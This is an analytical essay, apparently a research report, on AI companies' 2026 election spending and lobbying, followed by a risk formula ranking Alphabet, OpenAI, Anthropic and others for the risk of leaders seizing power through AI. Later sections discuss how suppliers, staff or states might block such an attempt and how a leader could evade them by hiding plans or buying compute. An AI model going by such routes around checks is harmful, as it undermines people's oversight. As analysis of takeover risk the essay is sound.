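Leading the Future helped oppose a candidate who lost, but another supporter of regulation won the seat. Public First spent almost twice as much and lost. The contest also contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, the leader of an AI safety advocacy group, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." In late June, Fortune (2026) cited a tally in which groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections and groups favoring lighter rules had spent $22 million. However, much of the safety side's money came from an AI company, which is awkward for a movement that aims to restrain AI companies.

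After New York, Leading the Future became more cautious. According to Sledge's analysis of FEC records, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

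A political committee can look more powerful than it is by backing candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this using the record of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model. Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A committee could raise its success rate further by giving $10,000 to every incumbent certain of reelection. These donations wouldn't change any results, though they might still earn the winners' goodwill.

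AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, whichever side of the AI debate had paid. These defeats are weak evidence that voters rejected candidates because of AI money. Democrats won control of Congress with what was by some measures their best result since Watergate, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes for Congress. A poll cited in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but more said this about corruption and the cost of living.

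Voters decided on data centers more directly, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes threaten the expansion plans of both large tech companies and specialist AI labs, and spending on candidates did not prevent them. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Meta concentrated on state politics, where a few million dollars can have more influence. Its committees backed candidates of both parties, especially in states considering AI laws or limits on data centers. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists one Meta committee for races in Texas and another for Illinois. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) noted that Meta and Google also created a $10 million super PAC to support candidates for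 the California legislature. Since most American laws on frontier AI come from the states, a friendly majority in that legislature might be worth more to these companies than another ally in Congress.

### The attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that developers could not follow fifty different sets of rules, and that having so many would burden startups most and help China. Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules ready, so the bill would leave most of AI unregulated.

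The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to accept a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The specialist labs disagreed with each other. OpenAI had already asked the White House to protect developers from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in The New York Times, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology that changes so fast, and proposed a national transparency standard for frontier developers instead.

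The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, defeating the companies that spent most on lobbying even though they agreed with one another and had a sympathetic president. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Leading the Future went into the midterms seeking a federal law that would override those laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign to punish lawmakers who push for state rules, with Bores as its most prominent target.

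OpenAI's position on this issue was closer to the incumbents' than to Anthropic's, so it is hard to treat lobbying for weaker rules as typical of either kind of company. Anthropic's proposed standard would also have burdened the company less than it may seem, since it already published much of what the standard would have required. A rule can benefit the public even if it burdens the company proposing it less than that company's competitors.

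### Calls for oversight and the charge of regulatory capture

By the summer of 2026 some people in the industry were asking for much stronger rules. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to do so and paused training of its most capable models. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, so it had backing from both large tech companies and specialist labs.

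Few binding laws followed. On September 29, leading AI executives, including Zuckerberg, signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding." That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a dangerous training run. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay addresses the feedback loop that worries Forethought and, unlike most safety rules, would apply to unreleased models.

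David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt startups. Amodei answered that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's law, which has lighter duties for smaller companies.

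Amodei's answer deals well with small startups but less well with companies close to the frontier. Suppose, with invented figures, that one lab is six months ahead of another and a new law makes each wait 75 days before using its best model for research. The gap stays at six months if both have to wait, but it grows to about eight and a half months if the leader passed that stage before the law took effect and only the follower has to wait. Outside testing also has fixed costs, which a company with Alphabet's revenue would hardly notice. The plan could therefore protect today's leaders even if Amodei is sincere.

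Regulatory capture also requires a regulator that favors the company. Anthropic was still in court with the government over its designation as a supply-chain risk when Amodei proposed letting officials stop the company's training runs. A company that wanted a friendly regulator would probably have waited for a friendlier administration. But laws last longer than administrations, and a later administration might apply the same powers gently to Anthropic and harshly to its rivals. The details of the proposal matter more than Anthropic's motive, especially who appoints the evaluators, whether they can publish what they find, and whether a court can overrule a decision to block or permit training.

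Sacks's allies Andreessen and Horowitz also have a financial interest in AI regulation. They invest in AI companies and are spending tens of millions of dollars to keep regulation light. If an industry can capture regulation by writing strict rules that only it can meet, it can also do so by preventing strict rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen and Horowitz in a small group of donors with a financial interest in the rules.

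### Influence that the disclosures miss

Some of the most valuable influence involves no lobbying fees or campaign donations. Issue One notes that Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Andreessen sit on the White House's council on AI. It also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai from testifying to a Senate committee about child safety. Issue One campaigns against money in politics, and its account of these events is the least flattering, but the appointments alone give three incumbents a formal role advising on AI policy. Meta and Google also donated to Trump's new White House ballroom. The public learned about many of the project's donors from secret documents The Washington Post obtained rather than from lobbying reports.

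NetChoice and TechNet, trade groups that represent technology companies, together reported $500,000 of federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Their reports do not show which member asked for which position, so a company can support one position in public while paying an association that argues for another.

Customers can also be useful allies. A hospital that runs on Microsoft's cloud may oppose a rule that would interrupt its service, and officials will treat the objection as the hospital's opinion rather than Microsoft's. Large tech companies have far more customers of this kind than the labs do, though the labs are gaining them quickly. If Amazon did privately warn officials about Anthropic's models in June, it may not have spent anything on the conversation that the law requires it to report.

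The disclosures are least useful for measuring how much the fear of election spending deters politicians. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donates to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he got involved because a rich and ruthless opponent might stop politicians from saying anything. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election. If a state legislator drops an AI bill because of what happened to Bores, no FEC filing will show it, and the committee that frightened them may never have spent money in their district.

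## How owning several layers should change the rankings

Almost nobody who has ranked AI companies or their leaders has counted the outsiders who could refuse to cooperate with them. Alphabet and Anthropic have models of similar quality, but Anthropic's run mostly on machines owned by other companies, any of which might object to Anthropic's plans. A simple formula shows how much this difference should matter and how much the answer depends on guesses about suppliers, employees and governments.

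### A formula for comparing companies

A company could gain unchecked power by seizing it, through economic dominance or through political influence. For any one of these routes, we can write its risk as:

Risk = T × C × (1 − b)ᵏ × (1 − g)

- T is the chance that the company's leaders try.
- C is the chance that their AI and other assets are good enough to succeed if nobody stops them.
- k is the number of outside suppliers they need.
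- b is the chance that any one of those suppliers blocks the attempt, for example by switching off a data center.
- g is the chance that the company's own staff or the state stops it.

Suppose a lab's chief executive has a 10% chance of trying to seize power and a 20% chance of having AI good enough to succeed. The lab needs two suppliers, each with a 50% chance of blocking the attempt, and staff or the state would stop it half the time. The risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one in 400. A full-stack company with the same odds but no outside suppliers has a risk of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one in 100. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

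We can compare two companies without knowing the true numbers, because any factor they share cancels out. If b is 0.5, the lab keeps (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 of its risk, while the full-stack company keeps all of it. If g is the same for both, the lab ranks higher only if its T × C is more than four times the full-stack company's. If b is 0.2, the lab keeps (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 of its risk, and the threshold falls to about 1.6 times.

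A full-stack company may also have weaker models. Suppose its C is half the lab's and both sets of leaders are equally likely to try. If b is 0.2, the lab ranks higher, by 0.64 to 0.5. If b is 0.5, the full-stack company ranks higher, by 0.5 to 0.25. The order changes when b is about 0.29. Owning every layer therefore matters much more for Alphabet, whose models are close to the best, than for a company such as Amazon, whose models are not.

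No company has a k of zero, since even Alphabet needs TSMC to make its chips. But the labs' suppliers need TSMC too, so counting it raises k from two to three for the lab and from zero to one for Alphabet, which doesn't change the threshold.

### When staff or the state can stop one company more easily

The threshold changes if g differs between the companies. The lab ranks higher only if its T × C exceeds the full-stack company's by a factor of more than:

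(1 − g of the full-stack company) ÷ [(1 − b)² × (1 − g of the lab)]

In 2026 the US government disrupted Anthropic's business within days, while its antitrust cases against incumbents took years. Suppose, then, that g is 0.6 for the lab and 0.3 for the full-stack company. The threshold rises from 4 to 7 when b is 0.5, and from 1.6 to 2.7 when b is 0.2. But a big company has more employees who might object and more regulators watching it, so g could instead be higher for the company. If we swap the two values, the thresholds fall to 2.3 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the lab ranks higher even if its T × C is slightly smaller than the company's.

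An overseer that a company creates for itself should add little to g. Stanger gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Courts, and employees who would be hard to replace, should add more to g.

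### Whether suppliers would block a lab

The formula heavily discounts the labs' risk because they rent, and several facts suggest that the discount is too large. The most obvious is that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. If one of a lab's two suppliers would never act because of its investment, only the other's b counts. The lab then keeps half of its risk when b is 0.5, and the threshold falls from four to two.

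Suppliers may also have no clear moment to act. Amodei's January 2026 essay *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, which ranks AI companies below states, suggests that someone might take over a country using only AI surveillance and propaganda, and that it might never be obvious what was going on. Amodei worries that nuclear deterrence would fail for this reason, but a cloud company deciding whether to cut off a customer would face the same problem.

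The formula is also wrong if suppliers' decisions are linked. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes a similar problem in safety equipment, where two pressure sensors are connected to the same tap. If solids plug the tap, both sensors fail, so the second gives less protection than it seems to. A lab's suppliers could also fail together because they heard the same reassuring explanation, feared the same government or were waiting for each other. If they always decide alike, the second supplier adds no protection.

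AI developers already make their own restraint conditional on one another's in this way. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers' calls for a possible pause all depend on companies in several countries stopping together, and that none of these developers has committed to stopping first. Google both develops AI and supplies Anthropic, so it might be just as reluctant to act alone in either role.

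The biggest problem is the assumption that a lab needs every supplier it has. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's compute came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. With b at 0.5, OpenAI's three suppliers would reduce its risk to 0.125 of its original level, and Anthropic's two would reduce its risk to 0.25, so OpenAI would look safer because it has more suppliers. But more suppliers can make a lab harder to stop. If OpenAI can move its work from Microsoft to Oracle, Microsoft's refusal only delays it. KubeDojo's *The Monopoly* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive terms further in April 2026.

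If either of two suppliers can replace the other, the lab is blocked only if both refuse. The chance that at least one cooperates is 1 − b², which is 0.75 when b is 0.5. When b is 0.2, the chance is 0.96 and the discount for renting almost disappears. The truth is probably between the case where either supplier is enough and the case where the lab needs both, because no single supplier could quickly take on all of a frontier lab's work, but a lab could carry out some plans with only part of its compute.

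| Assumption | Threshold if b = 0.5 | Threshold if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab needs both suppliers, and they decide independently | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Their decisions are halfway between independent and identical | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| They always decide alike, or one of them would never act | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Either supplier can replace the other | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The lab needs both, and g is 0.6 for the lab and 0.3 for the full-stack company | 7.0 | 2.7 |
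| The lab needs both, and g is 0.3 for the lab and 0.6 for the full-stack company | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Each threshold is how many times larger the lab's T × C must be for the lab to rank higher. The right-hand column fits the evidence better, because suppliers have negotiated rights that mainly protect their money. Amazon's reported warning to the government about Anthropic's models shows that b is not zero, although Amazon did not switch anything off.

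### What comes with an extra layer

A company that builds its own data centers needs engineers to run them, and those engineers might refuse to help, just as a supplier might. It also has to deal with more regulators and owns property that a government could seize. A fair comparison has to count these new constraints as well as the ones the company escapes by owning more layers.

Let s be the chance that a company's own staff, or the state acting through one layer of its business, would stop the attempt. Each rented layer then multiplies a company's risk by 1 − b, and each owned layer multiplies it by 1 − s. If b is 0.2 and s is 0.1, a lab that rents two layers has (0.8 ÷ 0.9)² = 0.79 times the risk of a company that owns them, and the threshold falls from 1.6 to about 1.3. Owning the layers makes no difference if s equals b, and the full-stack company is safer if s is larger than b.

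The comparison therefore depends on whether an outside company is more likely to refuse to cooperate than employees doing the same job. The lab's chief executive cannot dismiss outsiders or give them orders, but employees know more about what their company is doing. We cannot yet say with confidence which of these matters more.

Owning many layers should count more heavily against a company as companies automate. If AI ran Google's data centers, s would fall because fewer engineers would be left to object. If Amazon automated its data centers just as thoroughly, its executives would still be separate from Anthropic's and could still refuse.

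Labs are also trying to own more layers. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI has worked with the chip company Broadcom on a processor called Jalapeño, which it planned to start using by the end of 2026 to avoid Nvidia's high prices. Even with its own chip, OpenAI would still depend on outsiders, because it needs Broadcom's help, a factory to make the chip and a data center to run it in. Owning data centers would reduce that dependence more. With b at 0.5, a lab that went from two necessary suppliers to one would double the risk it poses, even if its models didn't improve.

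### Leaders who try only when they can win

Terrorism researchers have already tested a formula much like this one, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, which American officials used to decide which buildings and power plants to protect. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula ignores correlations among its parts and how attackers adapt. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that ignoring those correlations can reverse a ranking, and concludes that nobody should use the formula.

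The same reversal can happen with AI companies. Suppose that a lab has an even chance of gaining a big lead over its rivals. With the lead, its leaders have an 8% chance of trying to seize power and an 80% chance of having AI good enough to succeed. Without it, the chances are 2% and 20%. The averages are 5% and 50%, which multiply to 2.5%. A steadier incumbent has chances of 5.5% and 55% whatever happens, which multiply to about 3.0%, so the incumbent seems to be the greater risk.

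But the lab's leaders are most likely to try when they are most likely to succeed. The risk is 0.08 × 0.8 = 6.4% if the lab has a lead and 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% if it doesn't. The average is 3.4%, so the lab is the greater risk. This link matters if many potential wrongdoers are opportunists, as Forethought suspects. It affects the labs more than Alphabet if their fortunes depend more on a sudden lead, so multiplying averages probably understates the labs' risk.

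Adaptation is harder to fix, because a leader who expected a supplier to refuse could buy data centers first, hide the plan or wait. Cox recommends working out an adversary's best response to each defense before relying on it. For a lab, this means treating a supplier's power to refuse as a delay rather than a permanent barrier. Brown and Cox also warn that an expert's estimate of an adversary's intentions can be worse than a random guess, which is a good reason not to give any named executive a value of T. Estimating a ratio between companies requires less guesswork, but still some.

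### Adding scores, multiplying them and counting twice

Giving each company a point for every layer it owns would be simpler, but it would ignore the quality of what the company owns and treat a lab that rents enormous amounts of compute as if it had none. Under this method, Alphabet would get four points, and OpenAI and Anthropic would get two each.

If we score what each company can use, whether or not it owns it, we deal with both faults, but we still have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose an incumbent scores 9 out of 10 for compute, 3 for its models and 9 for its users, and a lab scores 6, 9 and 6. Both totals are 21, but if we multiply the scores, the lab is a third ahead, with 324 to the incumbent's 243. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that when we add scores, a surplus in one area can always make up for a shortage in another. Multiplying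 allows less of this, especially when a score is low.

Multiplying is better for the seizure route, where billions of users are little help without a strong model. Adding is better for economic dominance, since a company with a mediocre model can still get rich by renting out data centers. Political influence is also closer to adding, because a company without many users can buy some of the access it lacks.

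Either method goes wrong if it counts the same thing twice. According to the OECD's handbook, if two indicators measure one underlying quality, that quality gets the weight of both. Alphabet's data centers, for instance, could raise its scores for compute, cloud services and being full-stack. Each increase seems reasonable by itself, but together they could make Alphabet look several times more dangerous because the same data centers are counted three times.

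Suppose Alphabet sold its data centers and rented them back on the same day. It would have as much compute as before, so C would not change (apart from the money it received), but the new owner could refuse to serve Alphabet. Ownership of the data centers therefore belongs in k, and the amount of compute they provide belongs in C. Any further bonus for being full-stack would count the data centers again.

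However, two indicators can be correlated without measuring the same thing. The OECD's handbook gives the example of internet use and website ownership among firms, which had a correlation of 0.88 in one dataset, but there might still be good reasons to count both. We have to make a similar judgment when the state acts through a supplier. If the Pentagon had forced Amazon and Google to drop Anthropic, we could count that under b or g, but not both.

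### Correcting the published rankings

Amodei's essay gives a ranking without scores, so we cannot multiply a company's rank by four or by 1.6. We can only divide his tier of AI companies into smaller groups. Alphabet has all the advantages he attributes to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their data centers, and Anthropic also has a smaller public audience. Microsoft and Amazon have the data centers and the users but weaker models. Alphabet therefore belongs at or near the top of the tier for the risk of seizing power, with OpenAI and Anthropic close to it and the other incumbents below.

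It is less clear whether Alphabet should rise above the company tier. Unlike most of the undemocratic countries that Amodei places just above companies, Alphabet has frontier models as well as data centers. But those countries have police, courts and armies. Without scores, we cannot tell whether Alphabet's models would make up for its lack of these.

The formula supports Amodei's decision to rank powerful states above companies. A government that wants AI for repression can usually choose among several suppliers. If three developers could each do the work, and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, at least one would agree 87.5% of the time. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced an agreement within hours.

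The Economist's ranking of tycoons needs more changes because three of its five measures (revenue, workforce and market value) reflect the size of a company. A fourth, personal wealth, depends heavily on market value when a founder's fortune is mostly in the company's shares, so a rise in Amazon's share price lifts Jeff Bezos on both measures. Counting size only once would reduce the advantage of the big incumbents' founders. A large workforce should also count partly as a restraint on a leader's power, which would move the leaders of labs with few employees up the ranking.

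The score for control also needs correcting. The Economist marked Amodei down for owning only a small stake in Anthropic, but the founders' special share gives him more influence than that stake suggests. Alphabet's score should be based on Larry Page and Sergey Brin rather than Demis Hassabis.

One combined list hides how differently people rank for economic dominance and for seizing power. After these changes, Bezos would probably remain near the top for economic dominance but fall far for seizing power, since he has neither a frontier model nor a majority of Amazon's votes. Zuckerberg would fall less because he controls Meta. Altman and Amodei would rise for seizing power but stay low for economic dominance.

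The Future of Life Institute's safety grades provide some information about g and very little about C or k. The institute averages six areas equally, so governance makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. A company can offset poor governance with detailed technical documents. Multiplying the six scores would not be better, because six of the nine companies, including Meta, got an F for existential safety. An F counts as zero, so all six would score zero overall however much their governance differed.

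The governance grade is better used alone, as weak evidence. If each full grade point is worth ten percentage points of g, Anthropic's B gives it a g of 0.30 and Google DeepMind's C- gives it 0.17, which makes DeepMind's risk about 19% higher. With b at 0.2, needing two suppliers makes a difference of 56%, so even rough evidence about suppliers should count for more than these grades.

### A revised order for each route

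The table ranks six companies, with 1 as the greatest risk. It gives ranges because nobody knows nearly enough to justify a single order.

| Company | Seizure of power | Economic dominance | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1–3 | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 1–4 | 3–6 | 3–5 |
| Anthropic | 1–4 | 3–6 | 4–6 |
| Meta | 2–4 | 4–6 | 1–2 |
| Microsoft | 5–6 | 2–3 | 3–6 |
| Amazon | 5–6 | 2–5 | 3–5 |

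The ranges for seizure come from putting rough guesses into the formula. C, a relative score rather than a probability, is 1 for Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.5 for Meta, and 0.3 for Microsoft and Amazon. The labs need two suppliers, and b is between 0.05 and 0.25 because suppliers seem unlikely to act. The evidence about staff and the state is mixed, so g is the same for labs and incumbents. The labs' leaders are assumed to be between 0.8 and 2 times as likely to try as the incumbents' leaders. Values below 1 allow for a mission that restrains leaders, but most of the range is above 1 because a mission seems more likely to help them justify taking power.

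On those figures, Alphabet scores 1 and each lab scores between 0.45 and 1.81. If b is 0.15 and everyone is equally likely to try, each lab scores 0.72 and Alphabet comes first. A lab overtakes Alphabet only if its leaders are about 1.4 times as likely to try as Alphabet's. Nobody can measure T well enough to rule that out, so the three frontier developers are too close to rank confidently.

Meta ranks above a lab only if the lab's suppliers are fairly willing to act and its leaders are less inclined to try. But Meta would move up quickly with a better model, because it owns most of its compute and Zuckerberg controls its board. Epoch AI notes that Meta has signed deals to rent some cloud compute, so it isn't completely independent. Microsoft could also rise if its rights to OpenAI's technology let it run OpenAI's best models without OpenAI's help.

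For economic dominance, k hardly matters. Suppliers have no reason to block lawful sales that make them money, so b is close to zero. Even if b were 0.05, needing two suppliers would raise the threshold to only 1.1. Owning several layers matters here because it adds to C. Alphabet comes first because it leads the six in both profit and compute, and it also has a frontier model. Microsoft is second on both measures and Amazon third, but Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly that a lab might pass Amazon.

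A developer that gained a large and lasting lead in automated research could move to the top of the ranking for dominance. Alphabet and Amazon would also gain from Anthropic's success, as its investors and suppliers. Customers could restrain any of these companies by leaving, but Stanger notes that they cannot take their history with an AI system to a competitor. Leaving therefore becomes harder the longer they use the system.

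Suppliers matter even less for political influence, since no cloud company can stop a customer from hiring lobbyists. T is close to 1 for all six companies because they all lobby already. Meta and Alphabet rank highest because they have large political budgets and products that reach billions of people, and Meta's leader can act with the agreement of few others. OpenAI's audience could put it third, ahead of two incumbents that spend more on lobbying. Anthropic has a smaller audience than OpenAI, but by 2026 it was spending more on lobbying.

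Elon Musk's combined companies would rank second to fourth for seizing power, because they own one of the largest computing clusters, according to Sacra's *xAI Vertical Integration Playbook*, but none of the three best models. They would rank third to sixth for economic dominance. They could rank first for political influence, since Musk owns a social network and Mother Jones' *Number Go Up* (2026) put his fortune at $830 billion.
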